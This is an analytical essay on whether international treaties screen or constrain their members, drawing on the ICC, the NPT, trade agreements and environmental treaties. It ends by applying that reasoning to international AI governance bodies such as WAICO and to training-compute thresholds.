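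Some of the governments with most to fear from the court joined it, which is good evidence against the simplest screening story. The evidence that joining reduced violence is weaker. Governments may join when a war is already winding down, and violence would then fall after ratification even if the court had no influence. A government might also expect to use the court against rebels while protecting its own side. Simmons and Danner reply that governments are just as exposed to the court's jurisdiction as rebels are. That is true in law, but investigators need evidence, witnesses and access to territory, and Simmons and Danner acknowledge that governments withheld evidence from earlier tribunals and denied witnesses passports or visas.

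### When the United States asked members for an exemption

After the International Criminal Court was created, the United States pressed both members and non-members to sign agreements promising not to surrender Americans to it, and threatened to cut military aid. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, used this campaign to test whether governments that had already joined kept their commitment when a powerful state suddenly gave them a reason to break it. Most treaty studies instead compare the conduct of members and non-members in ordinary years, when many members may have no wish to break the rules.

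Kelley found that American power and threats led some states to sign, but did not fully explain which states signed and which refused. Many governments that refused emphasised the court's moral value. States with a strong rule of law at home also emphasised the importance of keeping their commitment. She concluded that governments care about the court for moral reasons and that commitments "do not just screen states; they also constrain."

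The two findings support different explanations. A government that refuses because it admires the court might have refused even if it had never joined, whereas one that refuses because it has given its word has been constrained. The finding that law-abiding states paid attention to their commitment is therefore more important. It still depends partly on the reasons governments gave, and a government that dislikes American policy may prefer to cite a legal duty.

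Refusal was also easier for some members than for others. Cotton's list of the agreements, current to May 2007, shows that American law exempted certain countries from losing military aid and that President Bush waived the penalty for others. A refusal is most informative when the member expected to lose something by it. Press reports in Kelley's bibliography describe Costa Rica hoping to escape a freeze on its military aid in 2003, and Botswana admitting, after days of denials, that it had signed. Cotton also lists some agreements as unconfirmed, in some cases because the other government had asked to keep them secret. Such governments probably expected criticism for signing, which suggests that membership had some influence on them.

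A member that signed may not have been breaking the treaty. Washington relied on Article 98 of the court's statute, which deals with conflicting international obligations. The court has neither accepted nor rejected Washington's reading of that article, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Kelley's test is therefore better evidence that governments felt bound by the treaty's purpose than that they obeyed a clear rule. Even so, it comes closer than most treaty studies to separating the effect of a commitment from the preferences that led to it.

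### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped nuclear programmes

Under the NPT, five recognised nuclear powers may keep their weapons and all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, those members can get help with civil nuclear technology. States with no interest in a bomb gave up very little by joining. An Argentine critic called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. States that wanted to keep the option of building one had much more to give up. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

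Detection of violations is much better under the nuclear treaty than under human rights treaties. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards agreements that open their nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that can keep such a treaty viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and a response. The system has failed at times. Iraq, for example, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

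*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Only North Korea had withdrawn in the treaty's first fifty years. This compliance record is excellent, but the states most determined to build a bomb either never joined or left first, so screening could explain much of it.

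Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate screening from constraining by applying Lupu's method to the NPT. They estimated each state's willingness to join from its decisions on other treaties and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than equally willing outsiders. They also found that leaving out this willingness would make the treaty look considerably more effective than it was. On their account, the NPT both screened states and constrained them.

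Here too, a record of joining treaties may miss what matters most. A government could readily join treaties on trade, the environment and human rights but want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour. Its record would make it look likely to join the NPT. If it stayed out and built a weapon, Fuhrmann and Lupu could attribute to the treaty a difference that the rivalry caused. They can control for such rivalries as far as the data record them, but not for a government's private estimate of the danger.

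Pressure from powerful states is a rival explanation. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes. He thinks sanctions look ineffective because the United States mostly imposes them on governments that the threat failed to deter. The same pressure can bring a state into the NPT. South Korea, which had begun work towards a weapon, ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. In a statistical comparison, the effect of American pressure could then look like an effect of the treaty.

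But the treaty can also make pressure more effective. Inspections can reveal a suspicious programme, and a breach of a formal promise makes it easier to persuade other governments to join in sanctions. If the United States would have applied the same pressure without the NPT, the treaty did not contribute to the result. If the pressure depended on inspections or on the promise, it is one way the treaty constrains its members. These cases are hard to separate statistically because in both, a member gives up its programme under pressure.

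The other quantitative studies are inconclusive. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 of them. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS also asks whether statistics can determine if the treaty reduces proliferation.

Members and outsiders are hard to compare because few states have ever tried to build a bomb and few have stayed outside the treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of 180 members (2%) and three of six outsiders (50%) pursue nuclear weapons. If a single outsider changed its policy, the outsiders' rate would become 33% or 67%. Researchers can get more observations by counting each state once per year, but India in 1985 and India in 1986 are not independent evidence.

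### Placebo and sensitivity tests

An apparent treaty effect in any of these studies could instead be due to an unmeasured cause. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how serious this risk is by looking for treaty effects where there should be none. Finding such an effect would mean the analysis was at fault, just as it would if a medical study found that a placebo cured a disease.

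They collected sixteen published studies of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country had a legislature. They reran 94 of the original analyses, adding only a variable for membership of the GATT or WTO. At the 10% significance level they used, membership should have had a significant effect by chance in about 10% of the analyses, but it did in about 34%. Membership appeared to reduce torture by 4.3% and raise life expectancy by about 2%.

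Some of these effects could be real, since trade might well make people healthier. Chaudoin and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires licences to trade certain animals and plants. The rate of false positives was similarly high. The treaty appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1% and the probability of political instability by 43%.

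The usual statistical remedies did not solve the problem and sometimes created new false positives. For instance, comparing each country with its own past doesn't remove the influence of a new government that joins several treaties and improves public health in the same few years. Some unmeasured causes also bias the estimate in opposite directions, so removing only one of them can increase the error.

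The 34% figure is rough because many of the 94 analyses came from the same studies. Most of the sixteen studies were not about treaties, and Chaudoin and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse in treaty research. They counted any significant effect, whatever its direction, so some of Hathaway's results linking ratification to worse conduct could also be false positives.

A placebo test would be especially useful for CEDAW and the NPT. If joining the wildlife treaty predicted better women's rights as strongly as joining CEDAW did, the improvement would probably come from whatever makes governments join treaties. Lupu's method handles this problem better than ordinary controls do because it accounts for a state's general tendency to join treaties. Kelley's study is less vulnerable to it than most because the American campaign gave governments a specific reason to abandon their commitment,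 but Kelley still has to separate the effect of the commitment from that of favoring the court.

Sensitivity tests start from the opposite end. They accept that some causes remain unmeasured and ask how strong these would have to be to account for the whole result. Chaudoin and colleagues adapt a method by the economists Altonji, Elder and Taber, which compares the unmeasured causes with the measured ones. A simple version of the calculation is

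required strength = estimate with controls ÷ (estimate without controls − estimate with controls)

Suppose the torture rate is 20 percentage points lower among a treaty's members than among outsiders, and 15 points lower after the researcher controls for income and democracy. The controls account for 5 points of the gap, so unmeasured causes would have to be three times as strong as the measured ones to account for the rest (15 ÷ 5). If the controls had cut the gap to 5 points, unmeasured causes a third as strong would be enough (5 ÷ 15).

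The answer depends on which controls the researcher chooses. If she controls only for rainfall, the estimate might fall from 20 points to 19, and unmeasured causes would seem to have to be 19 times as strong as the measured ones to explain away the estimate. The result would look secure only because rainfall has little to do with torture. Chaudoin and colleagues therefore insist that researchers choose controls based on what they already know about why states join and comply.

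### Entry costs and detection compared

The table adds the IMF and the WTO for comparison. The evidence of constraint is generally better where joining demands more of a state and others can detect a breach, but these two features often occur together, so the table can't show which matters more. CEDAW is an exception. It demands little of states that join and is weakly enforced, yet the evidence that it constrains them is better than for the torture convention.

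| Treaty | Cost of entry | Detection of breaches | Evidence of screening | Evidence of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention; civil and political rights covenant | Low | Poor | Weak for the main treaties; clearer for the optional complaint procedures | No reliable improvement |
| CEDAW | Low | Good for laws, poor for private conduct | Weak, since nearly every state has joined | Moderate, from matched comparisons |
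| ICC | Low at first, but leaders risk prosecution | Independent prosecutor who needs governments' help | Mixed, since both peaceful states and conflict-ridden autocracies joined | Moderate, from refusals of the American request |
| NPT | Low for states that want no bomb, high for the rest | Regular inspections, with some failures | Strong | Moderate but disputed |
| IMF Article VIII | Low for governments without restrictions | Good, through Fund consultations and data | Strong | Moderate, with estimates of about 6 to 24 points |
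| WTO since 1995 | High | Close scrutiny before entry, less systematic afterwards | Uncertain | Strongest for reforms before entry |

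## Whether stricter terms lose more members than they gain in change

Stricter entry terms require more of each state that joins, but fewer states may join. Political scientists call this a trade-off between a treaty's depth, or how much it requires of its members, and its breadth, or how many members it has. If the trade-off holds, founders who want to change as much conduct as possible can make the terms too strict as well as too lenient.

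Suppose states A, B, C and D score 8, 6, 3 and 0 out of 10 on some safety practice. To become members, they would raise their scores to at most 9, 8, 5 and 2 respectively. Each state joins if the required score is within its limit. Members then raise their scores to the required level, unless they already meet it. States that stay out don't change.

| Terms | Who joins | Members' average score after joining | Total change in conduct |
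|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | A, B, C and D | 4.75 | 2, all from D |
| 5 for everyone | A, B and C | 6.3 | 2, all from C |
| 8 for everyone | A and B | 8 | 2, all from B |
| 9 for everyone | A | 9 | 1, from A |
| Each state's own limit | A, B, C and D | 6 | 7, from all four |

Members comply fully in every row. As the uniform terms rise from 2 to 9, the members' average score nearly doubles, but the total change falls by half. Judging the organisation by its members' conduct would therefore favour the terms that produce the least change.

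Uniform terms do badly here because each level changes only one state's behavior. At 5, for instance, A and B already do more than the terms require, and D won't join. Separate terms avoid this by requiring as much of each state as it will accept. Founders could also make membership more valuable. If C valued membership enough to accept 8, uniform terms of 8 would bring in A, B and C and produce a total change of 7, the same as separate terms.

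### Starting with a small group

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an organisation will usually end up with deeper cooperation if it starts with a few committed states and admits others in sequence than if it starts with everyone. Its model assumes that members vote on one policy for the whole group.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest. Under simple majority voting, the members adopt the limit that the median member prefers. That is state 6's preference if all eleven join, but state 3's much stricter preference if only states 1 to 5 join.

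Whether the strict limit survives enlargement depends on the voting rule for changing it. Suppose the five founders adopt state 3's limit and require a two-thirds majority to alter it. When states 6, 7 and 8 join, five of the eight members would like a looser limit, but they need six votes, so it stays. If the same eight states had founded the organisation and voted by simple majority, they would have chosen a limit somewhere between the preferences of states 4 and 5. But once states 9, 10 and 11 join as well, eight of the eleven members want a looser limit, which is just enough to change it.

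In the four-state example, A and B could start with terms of 8 and admit C if it later became willing to meet them. The total change would then rise from 2 to 7. If all four started at 2 and needed unanimity to tighten the terms, D could keep them at 2 indefinitely. But the small group does better only if C's limit rises, since otherwise both approaches produce a total change of 2.

Admitting states in sequence also requires members to judge applicants well. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin simulated organisations whose members vote for applicants they expect to move decisions in their direction, in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*. In their model, members misjudge an applicant more often the more it differs from them, and a newcomer unlike the founders then votes for other states like itself. An organisation can drift far from its original purpose without any member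 intending it.

One of their examples is Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991 with a pro-market agenda. Its rhetoric changed markedly after it admitted Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. A former Brazilian foreign minister called the decision "a tremendous error" and said that the members had wrongly believed they could influence Chávez. Politics within the founding states had shifted too, so Venezuela can't account for the whole change. The simulations give some support to starting small, because organisations with similar founders changed less as they grew. But those organisations also admitted fewer new members, so they might never reach the states whose conduct most needs to change.

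### Different duties for different members

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between strict terms and wide membership comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If two states have agreed to strict limits on their own pollution, they don't have to loosen them to attract a third. The third state wants to be allowed to pollute more itself, but would rather the other two kept their limits.

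In his model, each state prefers a certain level of pollution for itself and zero for everyone else. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. If any of them refuses, pollution continues at the old level and there is another round of bargaining, which a different state may open. After the treaty takes effect, members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old levels.

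In his example, four states would each emit one unit if left alone, and a fifth would emit two. State 1 makes the proposal.

| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

State 5 gets lenient terms, yet its entry leads states 2, 3 and 4 to make much deeper cuts. They benefit from state 5 polluting less, so they are willing to do more in return, and the proposer takes advantage of this. The broader treaty also makes deeper cuts overall, although the proposer pollutes slightly more.

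However, state 5 would be better off outside the treaty, where it could pollute freely and still benefit from the other states' cuts. It joins in the model only because its refusal would prevent any treaty from taking effect in that round. Gilligan acknowledges that this is a limitation, because real treaties usually enter into force once a certain number of states have ratified them. His model shows that founders can admit a reluctant state without weakening their own duties, but not that the state would join if the treaty could take effect without it.

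The four-state example favors separate terms even more, because it leaves out bargaining and assumes the founders know each state's limit. In practice, D would have good reason to insist that it could accept only 1, and the founders might believe it.

Unequal terms can also cause resentment. If A and B refused to improve while C and D joined on easier terms, the total change would fall from 7 to 4. Gilligan cites the Kyoto Protocol as a treaty with separate limits, but it set emission targets only for a listed group of mostly rich countries. In 1997 the United States Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound developed countries without requiring commitments from developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

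The example also treats a point of change as equally valuable in every state. If D's conduct endangers everyone, two points from D may matter more than five from the others. Strict terms could also increase harm done outside the organisation, for example if factories moved from A and B to D to escape the terms.

Some subjects require a common rule. The European Community set a single tariff on imports from outside, which forced some members to raise theirs. When the tariff on frozen chicken went up, the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. A currency union has one money supply for all its members. Before the euro, European governments discussed letting a "hard core" of countries join first, and they set strict entry conditions on inflation and budget deficits. Founders have more freedom when they can negotiate terms with each applicant, as WTO members do.

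Governments can also make deep terms acceptable by allowing exceptions. Baccini, Dür and Elsig studied 587 trade agreements and found that the deeper ones were generally more flexible, though they also put more conditions on using that flexibility. Gilligan's point is related, but it concerns lighter duties for some members rather than an escape clause open to all.

### What ratification records show

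Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties open to every country. They recorded whether each treaty had certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, allowing for its age and subject.

Treaties with specific numerical targets attracted 30% fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no reliable difference. Treaties with dispute settlement procedures had 29% more ratifications, and those with assistance for all members had 79% more. Treaties that reserved assistance for developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications.

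Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments need not weaken treaties to attract members. But their result for numerical targets suggests the opposite, and their result for enforcement supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Their figures are compatible with enforcement provisions reducing ratifications by about 22% or increasing them by about 44%. They also recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and they accept that most may exist in name only, in which case governments would have little reason to stay out because of them.

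Negotiators may also have dropped the most demanding terms before any government had to decide on them, or failed to produce a treaty at all. The link between assistance and membership could partly run the other way, because negotiators who want most of the world to join are more likely to offer assistance to poor countries. Assistance still plausibly attracts members, since it lowers their costs and the association was strongest among the poorest countries.

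Ratification counts can also include countries that a treaty's strict terms don't bind. Bernauer and colleagues classed the Kyoto Protocol as having specific targets and enforcement. Their model predicted 64 ratifications and the protocol had 109, but many of those countries had no target to meet. Its popularity is better evidence for Gilligan's view that setting separate duties for different members attracts them than for the view that strict duties don't deter them.

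Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, reached a less optimistic conclusion in another study. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification. Countries were also less likely to ratify when ratification required a legislative supermajority. So the evidence on whether demanding terms keep states out is mixed, and none of it measures how much the states that joined changed their conduct.

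Research on the GATT and WTO does measure an effect of membership. The GATT began with 23 members, and its founders did not restrict it to committed free traders. Early members included India, one of the world's most protectionist countries. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) estimated how much more two countries traded when both were members, and how this varied with the size of the membership. Both the GATT and the WTO increased trade most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined, until it was no longer statistically significant.

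Bearce and colleagues blame deciding by consensus. As membership grew, governments found it harder to agree on new rules, and they could replace the tariffs they had given up with barriers the rules didn't cover. Under the GATT, more members also meant more governments that could block a ruling. Around 100 governments did agree on much deeper rules when they founded the WTO, but Bearce and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the United States and the European Community. The next round of negotiations began in 2001 and collapsed after 14 years.

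This is useful evidence about how an organisation changes after it starts, which Gilligan's model doesn't cover. But much else about world trade changed while membership grew, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. The finding also seems to conflict with evidence that trade rose most among countries that liberalised most to join. Both could be true if a few demanding accessions worked well while the average effect on all members declined.

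### Why lasting terms take longer to agree

Governments that want a deep agreement must still settle whose version to adopt. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. When governments care about the distant future, enforcement is easier because cheating puts years of benefits at risk, but bargaining is harder because whoever wins better terms will enjoy the advantage for years.

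In Fearon's model, two states prefer different versions of an agreement, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. In one of his examples, a state gets 1 a year from its preferred version, 0 from the other version, and −5 if there is no agreement. The two states' combined cost of having no agreement is therefore 10 a year. If they don't settle at once,

expected delay = advantage of the better version ÷ [discount rate × (1 + combined cost of no agreement − advantage of the better version)]

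With a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is 1 ÷ (0.10 × 10), or one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it by 5% a year, the expected delay doubles to two years. Each state knows that waiting hurts it, but it holds out longer because it now gains more by outlasting the other.

The result depends partly on the states having only two versions of the deal to choose from. If they could compromise between the two, they might agree immediately, though Fearon notes that they might still hold out when each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal.

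Fearon's cases suggest that governments do behave this way. In the GATT negotiations of the 1960s, the important concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority expired in 1967. In the later and larger Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Fearon interprets the early Cold War arms race similarly. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Inspection problems also hindered arms agreements, but Fearon thinks the dispute over terms mattered more.

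A test on a random sample of agreements supports his prediction. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. The end date may not explain the whole difference, because governments may choose open-ended agreements for subjects that are harder to negotiate anyway.

Fearon's argument also implies that an easy negotiation can be a bad sign, because governments have little reason to fight over the wording of an agreement they expect nobody to enforce. They may sign something vague or not bargain seriously at all. If founders add inspections and penalties to make entry terms effective, applicants are likely to contest those terms more fiercely.

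Shorter agreements are one way to reduce the conflict. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a treaty whose members cooperate only partly. In the model, a small membership can grow large, and countries do better under broad, shallow, short-lived agreements than under narrow, deep, long-lived ones. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to doubt the assumption that a small group must start with strict terms to achieve more in the end.

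### When outsiders join and when they build a rival

In negotiations among many states, the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. When talks with Britain over the European Community's single market stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form a free trade area of their own. Fearon expects such threats to limit hard bargaining, except by states that are essential to any agreement. An arms treaty between the superpowers, for example, could not go ahead without both of them, however unreasonable either one's demands were.

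Whether an outsider later wants to join depends on how much it can gain from outside. Gilligan distinguishes benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, from those they can't, such as the benefits of reduced CFC emissions. Each new member makes staying out less attractive when members can withhold the benefits, but otherwise increases what outsiders gain without joining, as with state 5 in Gilligan's example.

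Founders can sometimes offer a benefit only to members. The Montreal Protocol paid part of developing members' costs and restricted members' trade in CFCs with non-members. Bernauer and colleagues also cite the economist Scott Barrett's suggestion that members share the results of research under a treaty only with each other. Such benefits give businesses and governments outside the treaty a reason to reconsider, even if the treaty mainly protects something everyone shares.

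Excluding states can lead them to form a rival organisation if they can provide the benefits of membership to one another. Suppose a demanding organisation has six members and four states are outside. Each partner in an organisation is worth 1 to a state, and meeting the entry terms reduces an outsider's benefit by 4. An outsider that joins alone gains six partners and a net benefit of 2. If the four form a rival with no demanding terms, each gains three partners and a net benefit of 3, so they prefer the rival.

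However, if one of the four joins the original organisation, the other three may leave the rival too, because each would then gain 3 by following and only 2 by staying. If more states were outside, or entry were more burdensome, one defection would not be enough to draw the others away.

Something similar happened in western Europe. In 1960 Britain and six other countries outside the European Economic Community founded the European Free Trade Association, which removed tariffs on industrial goods without requiring a common external tariff. Britain applied to join the Community the following year. France vetoed its entry twice, but in 1973 Britain and Denmark left the association to join the Community. They wanted access to its larger market despite its heavier obligations. The Community would have found it much harder to attract members from a rival that had an equally large market, or whose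 members would have rejected its terms whatever the benefits.

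## AI entry terms that cost most states nothing

Most of the treaties discussed so far required something of nearly every state that joined. Almost any government can ration foreign currency, tax imports or mistreat prisoners, so a promise not to do so limits all of them to some degree. But very few states host a company that trains the most capable AI models. If an AI agency's main rules apply only to that kind of training, most states can accept them without changing their laws or budgets, and will comply fully from the first day.

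The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest parallel, because it required little of states that did not want nuclear weapons. But even those states had to open any research reactors to inspectors.

### Duties that start at a threshold

Regulators often identify powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

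A rough calculation shows how few places can reach the higher figure.

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

A government whose companies have neither the chips nor the money for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can promise to test and report every such run without having to do anything. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a company uses 40% of that capacity, the run takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs nearly $140 million.

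An agency could instead attach the duty to the developer's home state. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, a rule about where training happens binds the Gulf state, while a rule about developers binds the United States. Under either rule, most governments have no duties.

### Where the training and the chips are

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures probably understate how concentrated frontier development is. Chinese developers have since become stronger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

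Computing power is similarly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists large AI computing clusters, with about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are a rough guide, because the list covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since. Smaller facilities are only slightly more widespread. Oxford University researchers found specialised AI data centres in 32 countries, according to data published by The New York Times in June 2025.

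### Two measures of reach

One way to measure an agency's reach is to count its members.

share of states = member states ÷ all states

The other is to ask how much of the relevant activity takes place under its rules.

share of frontier training = frontier training in member states ÷ frontier training in the world

The two measures roughly rise together for most treaties, but for AI they can move in opposite directions. The table compares two real memberships and two hypothetical ones. It uses the 75% and 15% figures for computing power as a stand-in for frontier training, and counts states as a share of the 193 UN members.

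| Membership | States | Share of states | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, which includes China but not the United States | 38 | 20% | 15–25% |
| The countries that called for tougher oversight in September 2026, without the United States or China | 21 | 11% | At most 10% |
| The United States and China alone | 2 | 1% | 90% |
| Every state except those two | 191 | 99% | 10% |

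An agency with the last of these memberships would include nearly every government in the world but only a tenth of the computing power. Its share of frontier training would probably be even smaller, because companies use many data centres to run existing models for customers rather than to train new ones.

Compliance rates become even less informative when most members do no training that the rule covers. Suppose an agency has 100 members and requires tests on every model trained above the threshold. One member hosts 75 units of such training, another hosts 15, and the other 98 host none. If the first member ignores the rule and the second follows it, 99% of members comply, but only 15 of the 90 units, or 17%, meet the standard.

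A large share of frontier training doesn't show that the agency has changed anything either. If the member with 15 units tested its models before joining, the treaty effect is zero. The second measure therefore sets an upper limit on how much training the rules could affect directly, while the first sets no such limit.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said any willing government could join and the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. No country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well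 as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

The signatories became founding members by signing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry briefing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

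Ratification has been slower. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, and its foreign ministry said that China was the first to do so (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). So at least two of the 38 had taken the step that binds them, and one of them is a frontier state.

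The agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, voting procedures and membership rules. A Chinese state television report, republished in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), calls the organisation a platform for exchange and cooperation and assures countries that joining won't affect their dealings with third parties or put unnecessary constraints on their AI development. WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governing AI.

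Official accounts mention no reform a government must make before joining, and no inspections or limits on training. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, which could come from technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which six of the founding members belong, lists harmonising those standards among WAICO's functions. If members adopted a common standard and made it compulsory, companies in some countries would have to change their products, but until then a government can join without changing anything.

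A state that joins can also expect to gain something. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that, around the launch, President Xi Jinping said China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres. If much of this help goes to members, willing and unwilling states alike have reason to join, and their membership is no evidence of how they would treat a dangerous model. They may want Chinese technology or good relations with Beijing.

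This is a criticism of WAICO only if one judges it as a safety regulator. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that WAICO also aims to bridge the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it. Entry terms that kept out poor countries would defeat that purpose. A fairer test would compare members' access to AI and technical skills with what they would have had without the organisation. For China itself, the test is whether WAICO ever adopts a rule that changes how Chinese companies train their models. The assurance about constraints suggests that no such rule is planned for now.

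### The call for tougher oversight

In September 2026, just before the annual session of the UN General Assembly, a coalition of 21 countries instead called for stronger international oversight of the world's most powerful AI systems. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reports that the coalition included the Netherlands but not the United States or China.

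The coalition called for constraints on frontier AI, whereas WAICO's founders promised to avoid unnecessary ones. But joining the call doesn't commit a government to accept inspections or give up revenue, and most of the companies it wants to oversee are in other countries. If oversight works, these governments will be safer, and American and Chinese companies will bear most of the burden. A government could support the call for that reason alone, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept burdensome terms itself.

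The 21 governments may be sincere. Nobody has offered them a treaty with demanding terms, so they have had no chance to show what they would give up. The Netherlands could give up a lot, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government offered to limit what ASML sells in countries that refused oversight, it would put some Dutch export income at risk. Other governments would then learn much more about its intentions than they can from a joint statement.

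### What a costless signature can achieve

Supporters of broad membership can answer that a signature may be useful later even if it changes nothing today. Some of their reasons don't depend on socialization changing governments.

One reason is that developers can move. Suppose an agency's rules cost a developer 10, and moving its training would cost 4 to state W, 6 to X, 9 to Y and 12 to Z. The developer will move to the cheapest state that hasn't joined, unless moving costs more than following the rules. It therefore stays only if W, X and Y have all joined. None of the three trains frontier models, so their joining doesn't raise the share of frontier training under the rules. But if any of them stayed out, the developer would leave and the agency would lose training it already covered.

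This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer states than it might seem. A developer needs a great deal of electricity, a supply of chips, and some confidence that the government won't seize its property. A state that can't offer these gives up nothing by signing, and its signature doesn't take away anywhere a developer could have gone. A state that can offer them may be turning away billions of dollars in investment. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how well an agency has stopped developers from moving to avoid its rules. It would be better to list the states where a large training run could realistically happen and count how many haven't signed.

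Signing can also bind states before they reach the frontier. Suppose each of 40 signatories has an independent 5% chance of hosting frontier training within ten years. On average two will, and the chance that at least one will is 87%. Each government accepts the rules while the burden is remote and no domestic company is lobbying against them. The 1972 limits on missile defence came to bind the superpowers in a similar way.

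The number of states such a promise eventually binds depends partly on the threshold. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the $140 million training run in the earlier example will cost $35 million in five years, and companies in many more countries will be able to afford it. A fixed threshold would then bind states that now sign without hesitation. But members may raise the threshold as the most capable models grow, so that it continues to cover only the leading developers. States without a leading developer would then never have to do anything to comply. A signatory that reaches the threshold can also withdraw, and it will have more reason to do so once a valuable industry depends on being free to train such models.

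A third group of states matters because of what they supply. Besides the Dutch machines, frontier training depends on advanced processors, mostly made in Taiwan, and on memory chips, many of them from South Korea. An agency with these members could make it hard to train a frontier model outside its rules, even if the members trained none themselves. But the members would have to agree to withhold exports, which would be expensive for them. Admitting Taiwan would also be difficult, because it isn't a UN member and China opposes its entry into intergovernmental bodies. It joined the WTO as a separate customs territory, though, and an AI agency's founders could write a similar provision.

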